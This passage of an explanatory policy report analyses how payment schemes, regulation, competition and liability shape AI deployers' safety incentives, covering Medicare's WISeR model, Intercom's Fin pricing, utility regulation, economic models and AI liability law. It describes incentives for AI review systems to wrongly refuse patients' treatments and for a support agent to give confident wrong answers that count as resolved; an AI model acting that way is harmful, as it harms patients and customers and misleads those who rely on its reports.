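|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $1 million | $0.30 million | $0.4 million | $0.24 million |
| $0.60 | $1 million | −$0.10 million | $0.2 million | $0.06 million |

The contractor does better for society than the public manager if each dollar saved causes less than about 33 cents of harm. The public manager makes too little effort in both cases, but this is useful when savings are harmful. The full model also includes improvements in quality, which a contractor has more reason to develop because it can bargain for a share of their value. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought the case for public management was strongest in high-security prisons, where violence is a serious danger. Prisoners cannot leave for a better prison, so competition for customers does not protect them.

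In 2016, the US Justice Department's inspector general compared 14 private federal prisons with 14 public ones. The private prisons had more incidents per prisoner in most categories, but fewer positive drug tests. The two groups held different populations, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the contracts. Incident counts also depend on what guards choose to report.

### Where standards worked

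Standards worked best for power cuts because a minute without electricity is the harm customers want to avoid, and a meter or a telephone call can reveal it. The harm in Southern Water's case could be counted just as well, but the standard failed because the company controlled the evidence. Hospital deaths can also be counted, but judging a hospital by them requires knowing how sick its patients were, and much of that information comes from the hospital.

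Pflum (2011), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unverifiable Quality*, draws a similar distinction between dropped telephone calls or contaminants in water, which a regulator can measure, and the intensity of medical treatment, which is difficult even to define. Economists face the same limits as regulators, and have studied power cuts and readmissions partly because records of them exist. There is little evidence that cost incentives damaged less visible kinds of quality, but this is only weak evidence that they did not.

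A regulator could limit how long the health insurer takes to decide a claim and easily check compliance, as with the time a telephone company takes to repair a line. Wrongful refusals are more like a prison guard's use of force, which is harder to regulate this way. The insurer could meet the time limit by giving its doctors fewer minutes to check each claim, which could lead to more wrongful refusals.

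## How are AI deployers paid now, and what does that reward?

Since January 2026, Medicare has paid six technology companies to do work much like that of the hypothetical insurer's agent. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, doctors can ask one of these companies for advance assurance that Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine or implanted nerve stimulators. The company uses AI to compare the patient's records with Medicare's coverage rules. Software may approve a request, but a clinician must review every refusal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the programme the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model.

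Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each treatment, so a doctor can earn more by giving treatments that do little good. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that such care cost Medicare between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022.

### A quarter of the spending averted

Medicare's regular contractors also review claims. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, CMS bases their pay for these reviews on what the reviews cost. Their share *b* of each extra dollar of cost is therefore close to 0. They don't profit from wrongly refusing a claim or lose money by approving a wasteful one, but they also have little reason to make reviews cheaper.

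CMS does not repay the WISeR companies' costs, so their *b* is 1. Their income is a share of the money that their refusals save. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets out the calculation, which amounts to

fee for a refusal = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of claims for that treatment that the regular contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, since Medicare was already making those savings. The quality multiplier depends on a score for factors such as accuracy and speed.

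Suppose the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 5%.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Fee for one refusal | Refusals needed to earn $4.75 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $475.00 | 10,000 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $451.25 | about 10,530 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $427.50 | about 11,110 |

Under this formula, a company with the worst possible score would still receive 90% of its fees, and could make up the difference by refusing about 11% more requests. It earns nothing for an approval, so it misses out on a $475 fee if it approves a worthless injection. But it also earns $475 for refusing an injection that the patient needs, unless someone reverses the decision.

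Reversals are therefore the main financial penalty for a single wrongful refusal. Suppose a clinician's review costs the company $50 and an automatic approval costs almost nothing. A refusal that stands earns the company $425 after the cost of the review. If the doctor resubmits the request and wins, the company loses the fee and pays for a second review, for a total loss of $100. On these figures, wrongful refusals are profitable on average unless doctors get more than about 81% of them reversed.

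Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and can ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. But they cannot appeal to Medicare until they have given the treatment, billed for it and had the claim refused. If a patient cannot risk having to pay the bill, the case will never reach an appeal, and the company will keep its fee.

A company may refuse a request because paperwork is missing, and the guide's listed conditions for payment do not exclude such a refusal if the doctor gives up. A request made at least 120 days after a refusal counts as new, so a second refusal could apparently earn a second fee, although CMS elsewhere describes the fee as a single payment per patient for each treatment.

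The fee also doesn't depend on what the patient does next. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, a New Jersey doctor describes a patient who went to hospital for more expensive care before approval for a back procedure arrived. If the company had refused that request, CMS would have credited it with saving the price of the procedure, without subtracting the hospital bill.

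### The hospitals' objection and Medicare's reply

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, criticised the payment rule before the programme began, when it expected the companies' share to be only 10 to 20%. In *AHA Comments on CMS WISeR Model* (2025), it argued that audits might catch only the most blatant wrongful refusals and miss borderline ones, where an auditor would have most trouble proving an error. It asked CMS to pay a flat fee, and to record how long clinicians spend on each refusal the AI proposes and how often they overrule it.

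CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the payment method discourages wrongful refusals. A clinician reviews each refusal, the company pays for every resubmission, and CMS takes back the fee after a successful appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company that makes too many mistakes.

Expulsion is a much bigger threat than a 10% cut in fees, and auditing a sample of refusals can work well for errors this common. The value of the other safeguards is less certain. The clinician works for a company that earns money from refusals, and may defer to the software if she has too little time to read the file. Resubmissions cost the company money only if doctors make them. Healthcare Dive reported that by June 2026 members of Congress were asking CMS when it would release its audits.

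A flat fee would remove the reward for refusing, but it would not create a reward for careful review. EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained records by suing CMS. They show that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. Under WISeR's rule, Innovaccer would earn nothing for those approvals, whereas a flat fee per request would have paid it in full without any review.

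CMS is also introducing an exemption that spares doctors and hospitals with good records the paperwork. They qualify if they make at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approves at least 90% of them, so the company's own decisions determine who qualifies. If a clinic makes 20 requests and the company approves 18, the clinic becomes exempt and the company can no longer earn fees from its requests. Refusing one more request would keep the clinic in the programme. However, a clinic with so few refusals brings in little money, so the company may be glad to stop reviewing it.

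### The first months of WISeR

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters of complaint that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three. CMS questioned whether Virtix Health's pattern of refusals in Washington followed the programme's guidance. In their replies, Genzeon and Zyter, the Arizona company, mostly blamed the rushed start.

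These delays are weak evidence that the companies were trying to earn more fees, since a company earns nothing from a request while it is pending. But a company that bears all its staffing costs saves money by hiring too few reviewers. The quality score can reduce its fees by at most a tenth, so CMS's power to withhold payment or expel the company is the stronger deterrent. In February, CMS warned Innovaccer, whose online portal was late, that it would withhold payments if the company missed further deadlines.

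EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. The refusals were not necessarily wrong, since CMS had chosen the treatments because it suspected overuse, and some requests probably lacked documents that Medicare had always required but rarely checked. CMS later required Virtix to produce a corrective action plan and gave as its reason that Virtix had missed the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Lateness is easier to prove than a wrong decision, because a timestamp is enough and no doctor has to review the patient's file.

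The programme has reduced treatment. In a research letter published in October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. They estimated that in the first six months spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered treatments by 19.5% (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). They found no significant change in treatments that did not need approval (TechTarget, *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*), which makes it more likely that the programme caused the fall.

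Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary. The companies' fees do not depend on which it was. Some of the missing care may be delayed rather than refused. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two.

In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it in June, but that bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law, which runs out on 11 December 2026. In a planning document from June 2025, CMS listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to WISeR. A wrongful refusal or a three-week backlog would do far more harm with these services than with most of the treatments WISeR covers now.

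### Paying for results, answers and contracts

A deployer's pay can also depend on patients' health outcomes. CMS scheduled another Medicare programme, ACCESS, to begin in July 2026. It pays technology-based care providers a recurring fee for managing long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression. A provider earns the full amount only if enough of its patients reach measured targets, such as lower blood pressure.

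Under these terms, an AI health coach that patients ignore costs its owner money, whereas a WISeR company can profit from a patient who gives up. But the target is still a proxy for health. If the coach encourages an elderly patient to lower her blood pressure so far that she faints and breaks her hip, she may still count as a success. Blood pressure also varies from day to day, so some people who enrol after a high reading will have a lower one next time without treatment. A provider that recruited many such people could meet its target without giving better care. These are predictions from the payment terms, and ACCESS is too new to test them.

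The provider also bears its own costs, as American hospitals have since Medicare began paying a fixed sum per stay. If it replaces a nurse's monthly call with an automated message and the readings stay the same, it keeps the whole saving, even if the nurse would have noticed an unrelated illness.

Customer service companies have adopted a simpler kind of payment by result. In 2025 the software company Intercom charged 99 cents for each query that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. A query counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. Intercom therefore earned nothing when Fin passed a difficult question to a human, but could earn 99 cents when Fin gave a confident wrong answer that the customer believed.

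Suppose Fin receives 1,000 queries, answers 600 correctly and passes 400 to staff. At $0.99 per resolution, Intercom earns $594. If Fin guesses at 100 of the difficult ones and the customers go away satisfied, Intercom earns $693. The business that uses Fin pays the extra $99 but saves $500 if its own staff cost $5 a query. Both companies are better off until customers discover that a wrong answer made them miss, say, a refund deadline, and some never will. The price alone doesn't show whether Fin behaves this way, and Intercom would lose business if its clients noticed. Salesforce avoided rewarding false resolutions when it launched Agentforce at $2 a conversation in 2024, but that fee is the same whether or not the agent solves the problem.

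Governments buy technology under both fixed-price contracts, where the supplier pays for any additional safety testing, and cost-reimbursement contracts, where the government does. Under cost reimbursement, the government also pays for idle engineers and may pay the supplier to correct its own mistakes. American agencies generally buy commercial products at fixed prices and reserve cost reimbursement for work whose cost is hard to predict, such as developing a new weapon.

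Recent AI purchases have mostly followed the commercial pattern. The Defense Department's June 2025 agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, was for a fixed amount. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1 per agency. At that price, the developer pays for all the computing and any monitoring, and additional use brings in no revenue. The developer's reward must come from later contracts, so it has a reason to avoid failures that officials will remember at renewal. Under either kind of contract, an error that no official notices costs the developer nothing, unless the contract pays someone to look for errors.

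### Could governments regulate AI companies as utilities?

Some legal scholars want governments to treat large AI providers more like railways or electricity companies. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued for this in a 2024 article, "An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence". They divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and argue that a few companies dominate the lower layers because entering them is expensive. Their proposed remedies include separating businesses that operate in several layers, requiring companies to serve customers on equal terms, and creating public alternatives.

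Their main concern is market power. No government has yet capped the price of an advanced AI model or set an allowed return for its developer, so any prediction of how either would affect safety has to rely on theory and on evidence from other industries.

Under a price cap, the provider, like the claims firm in the earlier model, would probably spend too little on safety because much of the benefit goes to third parties. A tight cap would also weaken the commercial reward for a good reputation. The provider could comply with the cap by quietly replacing its model with a smaller one that costs less to run and makes more mistakes.

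An allowed return on capital would remove most of the reward for cutting costs, but it would favour safety measures that need capital over those that don't. Suppose investors require a return of 8% and the regulator allows 10%. If the provider buys $100 million of chips to run a second model that monitors the first, it earns $2 million a year above its cost of capital. If it spends the same amount on staff who investigate failures, it recovers the money but makes no profit. By Averch and Johnson's argument, the provider would buy too many monitoring chips and hire too few investigators. A provider that delays a risky product would do worst, because the delay creates no recorded cost for the regulator to repay.

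The regulator could repay safety spending separately, outside the cap. The provider would then want to classify as much of its work as possible as safety work. For example, research into why a model gives false answers may both prevent harm and make the product more attractive. An auditor could verify the researchers' salaries but could not tell which purpose they served.

Utility regulation also works best in industries with certain features, and AI has only some of them. One such feature is natural monopoly, where one company can serve a market more cheaply than several could. Training an advanced model costs a great deal and answering one more query costs little, which suggests a natural monopoly. But several companies sell competing models, and others publish models that anyone with enough computing power can run. The case for natural monopoly is stronger for some chips and cloud services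 than for models.

The technology also changes too quickly for a conventional price cap. BT's first cap required prices to fall by three percentage points a year relative to inflation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, a cap that held the price steady would be nine times too high after a year. If the regulator lowered the cap to keep up, it would have to decide whether each new model was the same product at a lower price or a better product that justified a higher price.

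Auditors can check a provider's total costs, but it is hard to assign those costs to particular services. Suppose a provider spends $1 billion training a model that it uses both in a regulated service for businesses and in an unregulated consumer app. Accountants may be able to justify assigning either 50% or 80% of that cost to the regulated service, whose customers would then have to cover either $500 million or $800 million. The provider may also buy its computing from a company that owns part of it, so the invoiced price may not match the market price.

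A regulator needs less information to enforce Narechania and Sitaraman's rule of equal treatment, because it can compare the terms that two customers receive without knowing the provider's costs. But refusing a customer is sometimes a safety measure. If a provider turns away a company that wants to run an unsupervised medical agent, it may be preventing harm or protecting its own medical product from competition. A duty to serve everyone would forbid the refusal whatever the motive, but if the duty had an exception for safety, the provider could cite safety when it was really protecting its product.

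## Will competition and customers make AI deployers invest in safety?

A travel agency that uses an AI chatbot to answer customers has some reason to care about safety even without a regulator. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may have to refund her and may lose her business. The model's developer has an indirect reason to care, because it can charge more for a model that causes its clients fewer such losses.

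In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses how strongly competition and customers motivate deployers to invest in safety when one developer supplies several of them. The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each deployer then negotiates a fee with the developer and decides how much further training to do itself. Finally, the deployers compete for customers. The developer pays nothing when a chatbot causes an accident, so it gains from safety only through its fees.

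### Topping up the developer's training

In Tsoy's model, a travel agency's cost per booking is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the fraction is the extra cost of accidents. The developer collects *n* examples for safety training, and the agency adds *k* of its own. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the developer's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than examples from its own customers. The accident cost depends on *b*, and β determines how quickly that cost falls as examples accumulate. Tsoy takes the formula's shape from neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall by smaller and smaller amounts as its training data grow.

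Suppose *b* is $2 and both exponents are 0.5. If the developer has collected 10,000 examples, they are worth 100 of the agency's own, and accidents cost 20 cents a booking. The agency could halve this cost by adding 300 examples of its own, and halve it again by adding another 1,200.

The agency stops when one more example would cost more than it saves. It therefore aims for a total of

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

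where λ is the price of an example and *A* is the profit the agency loses when its cost per booking rises by $1. If λ is $50 and *A* is $400,000, the target is 400, so the agency adds 300 examples to the developer's 100. If the developer's examples were worth 150, the agency would add only 250. Extra training by the developer therefore saves the agency money but does not make the chatbot safer, unless the developer's examples alone are worth more than 400.

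The target depends on accidents costing the agency money. If only one accident in eight were discovered, *b* would fall from $2 to 25 cents and the target from 400 to 100. The agency would then use the developer's model without modifying it. A wrongful refusal that the patient accepts saves the health insurer money, so the insurer has no such financial reason to train its agent to avoid one.

### Competition for customers

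An agency that lowers its costs wins customers from its rivals, so most of its gain is their loss. Competing agencies therefore do more safety training than would maximise the combined profits of the agencies and the developer. With five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each agency chooses a target of 400, while a target of about 230 would maximise combined profits.

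If the calculation includes customers' gains from cheaper bookings, the best target is about 420, and in this example the agencies would exceed it only if there were at least eight of them. Tsoy adds the harm that accidents do to customers in an extension. Including this harm usually strengthens the case for safety training, but it can weaken it, because training makes bookings cheaper, so agencies sell more of them, and even a perfectly trained model may cause some accidents. Tsoy's analysis does not include harm to people who are not customers.

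Having more competitors can also lead each agency to do less training. If there were two agencies instead of five, each would aim for about 515, because it would have more bookings and so gain more from a lower cost per booking.

### What the developer cannot charge for

Suppose the developer pays 62.5 cents per example. If it collected 40,000 examples instead of 10,000, they would be worth 200 of an agency's own. Each of the five agencies could then collect 100 fewer examples and save $5,000. The extra 30,000 examples would cost the developer $18,750 and save the agencies $25,000 in total.

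But the developer bargains with each agency after it has trained the model. If both sides have equal bargaining power, the developer's fees rise by only half of what the agencies save, or $12,500, so it would lose $6,250 by going beyond 10,000 examples. It therefore stops there, although the six firms together would gain $6,250 if it continued. The chatbots are equally safe either way, because the agencies make up the difference at greater expense.

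The calculation assumes a subscription fee. If the developer instead charges per token (a fragment of text that the model reads or writes), it collects only about 7,300 examples. Each extra dollar in token fees costs an agency more than a dollar of profit, because higher costs per booking also drive customers to its rivals. The developer can therefore gain less from a safer model.

### A weak rule that lowers safety

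Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe, even if firms already meet it. In their model, a developer works on the product first and a deployer then improves it. Both can work on safety and performance, and they share the revenue in fixed proportions.

Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, which the two firms split equally. Adding *s* units costs a firm *s*² million dollars. Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product therefore has 0.5 units.

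Now the regulator requires the deployer's product to have at least 0.4 units of safety. The developer knows that if it adds none, the deployer will have to supply all 0.4. This would save the developer $62,500 in costs and lose it only $50,000 in revenue, so it adds none, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4 units.

The table shows the results of several rules. Profits are from safety only.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for finished product | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
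|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | $300,000 | −$60,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

In this example, any safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applied only to the finished product would lower safety. A minimum of 0.6 would raise it, but the deployer would lose money on safety and stay in business because it earns $187,500 from performance.

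With minimums for both firms, each can rely on the other to do its part, and both double their effort and earn more. They could not achieve this by agreement, because once the developer had done its part, the deployer would earn more by cutting its effort back to 0.25 units. The developer would foresee this and not do its part either.

This result requires that work on safety does not affect the cost of performance too strongly. Suppose *s* units of safety and *p* units of performance together cost a firm

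s² + p² + 2csp

Each kind of work makes the other more expensive when *c* is positive and cheaper when *c* is negative. Laufer and colleagues prove that if *c* is between −1 and 1 for both firms, both would gain from some pair of minimums slightly above what they would choose voluntarily. Under the same condition, some weaker rule for the deployer alone lowers safety. Both results hold for any division of the revenue that gives each firm some of it. In 49,686 simulated games where the firms bargained over their shares before investing, some rules still lowered safety under all three methods of bargaining.

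### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

In Tsoy's model, setting a minimum for deployers never lowers safety. Suppose a regulator requires the agencies' chatbots to have training worth at least 300 examples. The agencies already aim for 400 and would make up any shortfall if the developer did less. The rule doesn't change what they do, so it gives the developer no new reason to cut back. In the other model, the deployer adds 0.25 units however much the developer has done, and fills the gap the developer leaves only because the rule requires it.

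The cost functions explain this difference. Tsoy's agencies pay the same price for every example but gain less from each additional one, so they aim for a total. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's deployer earns the same revenue from every unit of safety, but each unit it adds costs more than the last, so it adds a fixed amount.

Bargaining matters when a rule requires more than Tsoy's agencies would choose. If the developer cuts back, the agencies have to do more training themselves, so they pay lower fees. In the other model, the developer receives half of the revenue and bears none of the deployer's costs. If the two firms instead subtracted the deployer's costs before splitting the revenue equally, the developer would not cut back under the 0.4 minimum, because it would earn $156,250 by adding its usual 0.25 units and only $120,000 by adding nothing.

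Competition matters less here. The chance to win customers from rivals raises the agencies' target, so a weak rule is less likely to require more than they would do anyway.

Either model could fit the health insurer. If the insurer tests its agent on past claims and improves it until the error rate is acceptable, the insurer behaves like one of Tsoy's agencies. If it assigns three doctors to check refusals regardless of which agent it buys, a weak rule could lead the developer to do less on safety.

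In both models, a regulator can enforce safety. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement through audits and large fines, while Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari represent safety as a single number and assume strict penalties for falling below the minimum. If nobody can verify safety, a deployer can meet the minimum on paper while its system falls short of it.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, that become rarer with more training data. Tsoy assumes that safety training doesn't make the AI less useful, and that no agency gains enough from AI to drive its rivals out of business. The model is therefore of little help in understanding a race in which deployers cut safety work to launch first.

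### How investors react to AI failures

Share prices give some indication of how much an AI failure costs a company, because they reflect the lost customers, fines and lawsuits that investors expect. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. It used an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price after an event with the change expected without it. The failures reduced the companies' value, and small firms lost more than large ones. Inaccurate results cost companies most, followed by safety failures, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment.

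*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a much larger effect, an average short-term loss of 21%, but it covers only five American companies. A single company losing half its value would account for ten percentage points of that average. Companies with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, so their shares may have been vulnerable for other reasons.

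Event studies can show an effect that is due to chance, because share prices become more volatile around an incident and different companies' shares often move together. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrected for both problems in data from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant effect of cyber incidents across the market. The estimates for AI failures might also shrink after these corrections.

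Investors could encourage safety before anything goes wrong by demanding a higher return from riskier companies. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) looked for evidence of this using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. Of four kinds of AI-risk news, only news about misinformation had a reliable link to returns, and that news peaked mainly when governments were making AI policy. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little when one company's AI fails, and so has little reason to demand a higher return for that risk. A careless deployer may therefore be able to raise money as cheaply as a careful one. But Shen could not test the effect of technical failures directly, because the articles did not yield a separate measure of news about them.

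Companies rarely tell investors about specific AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked what 21 American listed companies filed with the securities regulator in the year after each of 307 AI incidents. The companies specifically disclosed only four of the incidents, and a related legal consequence of three more. Most of these seven disclosures concerned large losses or legal action, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' robotaxi business, Cruise. More severe incidents were not noticeably more likely to be disclosed, though seven cases are too few to establish a pattern. Investors could still have read about the other incidents in the press, since they came from a database built from media reports.

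American companies must warn investors of risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with these warnings. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. They had warned of the risk beforehand in 24% of cases where they had only deployed the AI system, compared with 58% where they had provided it. This suggests that companies expect many of these harms to cost them little, although Allmendinger and colleagues did not observe the costs. Some deployers may also have relied on general warnings about defective products.

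Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Tianqi Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance, which is how disclosure should work. But a deployer might be able to protect its share price by adding a paragraph about AI errors to its annual report, without making its system any safer. After an incident involving a risk they had already disclosed, companies left the warning unchanged in 45% of cases and revised it only in general terms in another 44%.

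Some companies did change their systems. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts and the press rather than to the companies' disclosures to investors.

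## Does making firms pay for harm afterwards work?

A court can make a firm pay for harm it caused without knowing what the firm spent on prevention, because the court needs evidence only of the harm, its size and its cause. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the legal scholar Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer fault from the event itself, without examining the car's data.

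In the earlier model of the claims firm, liability would also end the conflict between cutting costs and preventing harm. Under a fixed price, the firm spent 25 cents a claim on safety because it received only half the benefit. If it also had to pay for the harm to patients and hospitals, it would spend the efficient $1, and the regulator could keep the fixed price.

But this works only if every victim wins compensation. If one in ten did, the firm would bear 55% of the harm instead of 50%, and would spend about 30 cents. A court could multiply each award by ten to make up for the missing claims, but it would have to know how many victims never came forward.

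### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so the court has to judge how careful the firm was.

Suppose the health insurer can have no doctor, one doctor or two doctors check each urgent refusal by its AI agent.

| Doctors per refusal | Yearly cost of checks | Expected harm per year | Total |
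|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| 2 | $600,000 | $250,000 | $850,000 |

A strictly liable insurer bears the total, so it chooses one doctor. Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would also require one doctor. The insurer would comply, because the checks cost $300,000 and skipping them would cost it $1 million in damages. Patients would then bear the remaining $400,000 of harm.

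Who bears that $400,000 affects whether the insurer uses the agent at all. If the agent saves it $500,000 a year before these costs, a strictly liable insurer would lose $200,000 by using it and would leave urgent claims to its staff. Under negligence, the insurer would use the agent because it would gain $200,000, even though society would lose $200,000. This happens because courts judge how carefully a firm acted, but rarely whether it should have acted so often. The economist Steven Shavell identified this weakness of negligence in 1980.

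American courts often judge care by a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Under this formula, the insurer must hire the first doctor, who costs $300,000 and prevents $600,000 of expected harm, but not the second, who costs the same and prevents only $150,000.

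*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's internal risk assessments could give courts the probabilities and losses the formula needs. The paper would also treat a developer's failure to test its model rigorously against attack as strong evidence of negligence. But a firm that expects its victims' lawyers to read its risk assessments has a reason to write fewer of them. A court can also count the insurer's doctors more easily than it can tell how carefully they read each file, so the insurer could meet the standard by having one doctor approve every refusal after only glancing at the file.

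Strict liability avoids these problems but can make firms too cautious, because they pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit. If the insurer's agent also saved hospitals $300,000 in paperwork, society would gain $100,000 a year from it, but a strictly liable insurer would still not use it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence for general-purpose AI models partly because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues instead that courts should treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, for which American law already imposes strict liability.

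### Who is liable now

Most American claims over AI accidents fall under negligence. According to Lawfare, everyone already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, with more limited duties for other harm, such as damage to reputation. This general duty doesn't depend on a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) reports that companies selling legal help from AI frequently limit their liability in their terms of service. Their customers would also need a lawyer to sue, and they often turned to AI because they couldn't afford one.

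The law is less settled on how to divide liability between developers and deployers. Lior thinks that developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that deployers should pay a share when their own choices contribute to the harm. In 2026, Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act with a law that covers some of these cases. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that in discrimination claims where an automated system materially influenced an important decision, developers and deployers pay according to their relative fault.

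How liability is divided between a developer and a deployer matters most when one of them cannot pay. Suppose a jury blames a bankrupt deployer for 60% of a $10 million loss and the developer for 40%. If each owes only its own share, the victim collects $4 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all $10 million from the developer, which then has a reason to refuse customers who are careless or short of money. Some rules apply joint liability only to a defendant with most of the fault, so the victim here would again collect $4 million.

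European law is about to become stricter for developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have it presumed.

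A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court therefore still has to judge safety, though it judges the product rather than the firm's effort. This is fairly easy when a robot crushes a hand, but harder when a diagnostic system misses one tumour in fifty, because the court has to decide what error rate people are entitled to expect.

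The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It mainly makes manufacturers liable, including the makers of defective components. A deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it. An insurer that bought an agent to use in its own offices would normally do neither, so an injured patient would have to sue the agent's maker under the directive, or the insurer under national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, including claims against deployers, but withdrew it in 2025.

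Proving what caused a harm remains difficult under any of these rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

### A firm can lose only what it has

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Shavell showed in a 1986 article how this weakens liability. A firm with $1 million faces the same loss from a $2 million accident as from a $200 million one, so it ignores the difference. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* applies his point to AI legal services, many of which come from young companies with little money.

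Even one of the world's most valuable companies can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. The policy writer Dean Ball imagined a criminal using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so the most the company could lose is 16% of the damage. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Ball's conclusion that a company has little incentive to avoid such harm if doing so has a real cost today.

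Baker replies that the incentive is large, though smaller than it should be. Much of a company's market value is goodwill, which would disappear before damages reached $800 billion, so Baker assumes that such a company can lose only $400 billion. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected harm is $500 million, and the company bears $40 million of it.

The company would still spend more than 8% of the right amount on safety, because the first precautions reduce the risk most. Baker's figures fit an assumption that every $20 million of spending cuts the remaining risk by 90%. The table applies this assumption to three limits on the company's losses.

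| Most the company can lose | Its safety spending | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $13.3 million | $109 million |
| $800 billion | $19.3 million | $54 million |
| $5 trillion (all the harm) | $35.2 million | $8.7 million |

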